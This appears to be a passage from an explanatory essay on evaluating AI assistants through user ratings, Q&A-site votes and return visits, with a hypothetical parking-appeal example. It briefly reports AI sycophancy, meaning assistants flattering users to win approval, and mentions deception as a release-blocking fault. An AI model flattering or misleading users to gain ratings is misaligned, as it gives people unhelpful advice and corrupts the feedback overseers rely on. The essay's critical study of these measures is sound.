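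OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, to test for sycophancy before releases, and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes to let volunteers try a model early. It did not say it would stop using feedback. The sycophancy tests address the fault most directly, because they don't depend on whether users like being flattered. Long-term satisfaction is still a rating, and it is a better measure than a thumbs up only if users have since learned how the advice worked out.

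### What people upvote

Public question-and-answer sites have votes from far more people than any company could hire as raters. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and used the votes to test whether language models can identify what people respond to.

All answers to a popular question get more votes, so the team ranked each answer only against others to the same question and sorted them into four levels of engagement. It then asked models from four families to write answers aimed at each level. Another model scored all the answers on logic (explicit claims and support), affect (emotional appeal and appeal to values) and expression (how striking and memorable the writing is). Its scores agreed closely with people's scores on a sample of 100 questions.

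To increase engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Among real answers, explicit logic was weakly associated with fewer votes, while affect and expression were more strongly associated with more votes. A formula fitted to the AI answers to predict engagement from the three kinds of score ranked other AI answers almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.95, but its correlation on real answers was −0.07. Asking models to judge the real answers directly didn't work much better: Claude's rankings correlated with the votes at 0.18, and those of the other three models at between −0.13 and 0. As with the models that scored mathematics lessons, these models' rankings seem to reflect a shared standard of quality that doesn't match the criterion.

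The votes are also an imperfect measure of what people prefer. Zhang and colleagues showed 100 people pairs of answers, one from a real user and one from an AI, and asked which they would like or endorse. People chose the AI answer in 60 percent of comparisons (interval 52 to 68 percent), although they thought the real user's answer looked more human in 93 percent. When the team rewrote the AI answers to remove excessive explanation, people chose them in 67 percent of comparisons (59 to 75). The rewriting may have helped, but the difference could be due to chance.

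People therefore often preferred answers written in a style that doesn't attract votes on the sites. This may be because someone scrolling through a site votes on whatever catches their attention, while someone in a study reads both answers. Votes also depend on how early an answer appeared and how many followers its author has, and comparing answers to the same question doesn't remove those effects. Zhang and colleagues seem right to treat votes as signs of engagement rather than direct measures of preference. Neither the votes nor the choices show whether an answer was correct or helped anyone.

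### Whether engagement is an outcome

An upvote is a rating, even though the site counts it as engagement. A return visit is harder to classify, but it meets the definition of a downstream outcome because it happens after the conversation and the company records it whether or not the user rates anything. Return visits may be the right criterion for a company that wants to know whether a change will bring in more subscribers.

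Return visits are a much weaker criterion for whether the assistant helped. People return because they expect the assistant to be useful, and if they haven't yet learned how its earlier advice turned out, that expectation can contain the same mistakes as a thumbs up. Once they have learned, a return visit can add new information, but its meaning depends on what they came for. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company tracks whether people return because this shows the product is useful, and that less time in the product is often a sign it worked. Both can be true, but a usage record doesn't show which applies to a given person.

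Suppose the city takes six weeks to decide appeals. Appeals succeed 40 percent of the time with a confident letter and 60 percent of the time with a drier one. After one week, 80 percent of drivers with a confident letter have come back to the assistant, compared with 70 percent of those with a drier one. The share who come back after the decision depends on why they return.

| When drivers return | Confident letter | Drier letter |
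|---|---|---|
| Within a week, before any decision | 80% | 70% |
| After the decision, if 80% of winners and 30% of losers return because they trust the assistant or don't | 50% | 60% |
| After the decision, if 30% of winners and 80% of losers return because losers need help with a second appeal | 60% | 50% |

Waiting longer corrects the ranking in only one of the two cases. Facebook's two-year test of dropping quality signals suggests that waiting can be worthwhile. But a company that sees only return visits can't tell whether its users are loyal or still stuck.

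Usage trends have a similar problem. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations about mental health had more disempowerment potential in months when they made up a larger share of the feedback sample, with a correlation of 0.92. For software development, the correlation was −0.92. With only about 14 monthly figures, the mental health result could reflect people being drawn to disempowering conversations, or just two unrelated trends that happened to rise together. Sharma and colleagues add that the correlation could be positive even if users disliked disempowerment in every topic, as long as they disliked it less in some topics than in others.

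To find out what return visits mean, the company could ask a random sample of drivers two months later what the city decided. If it did this within an A/B test, it would have a control group and an outcome that matters to the driver. It would need to follow up with drivers who didn't reply, because those who lost may be less willing to answer.
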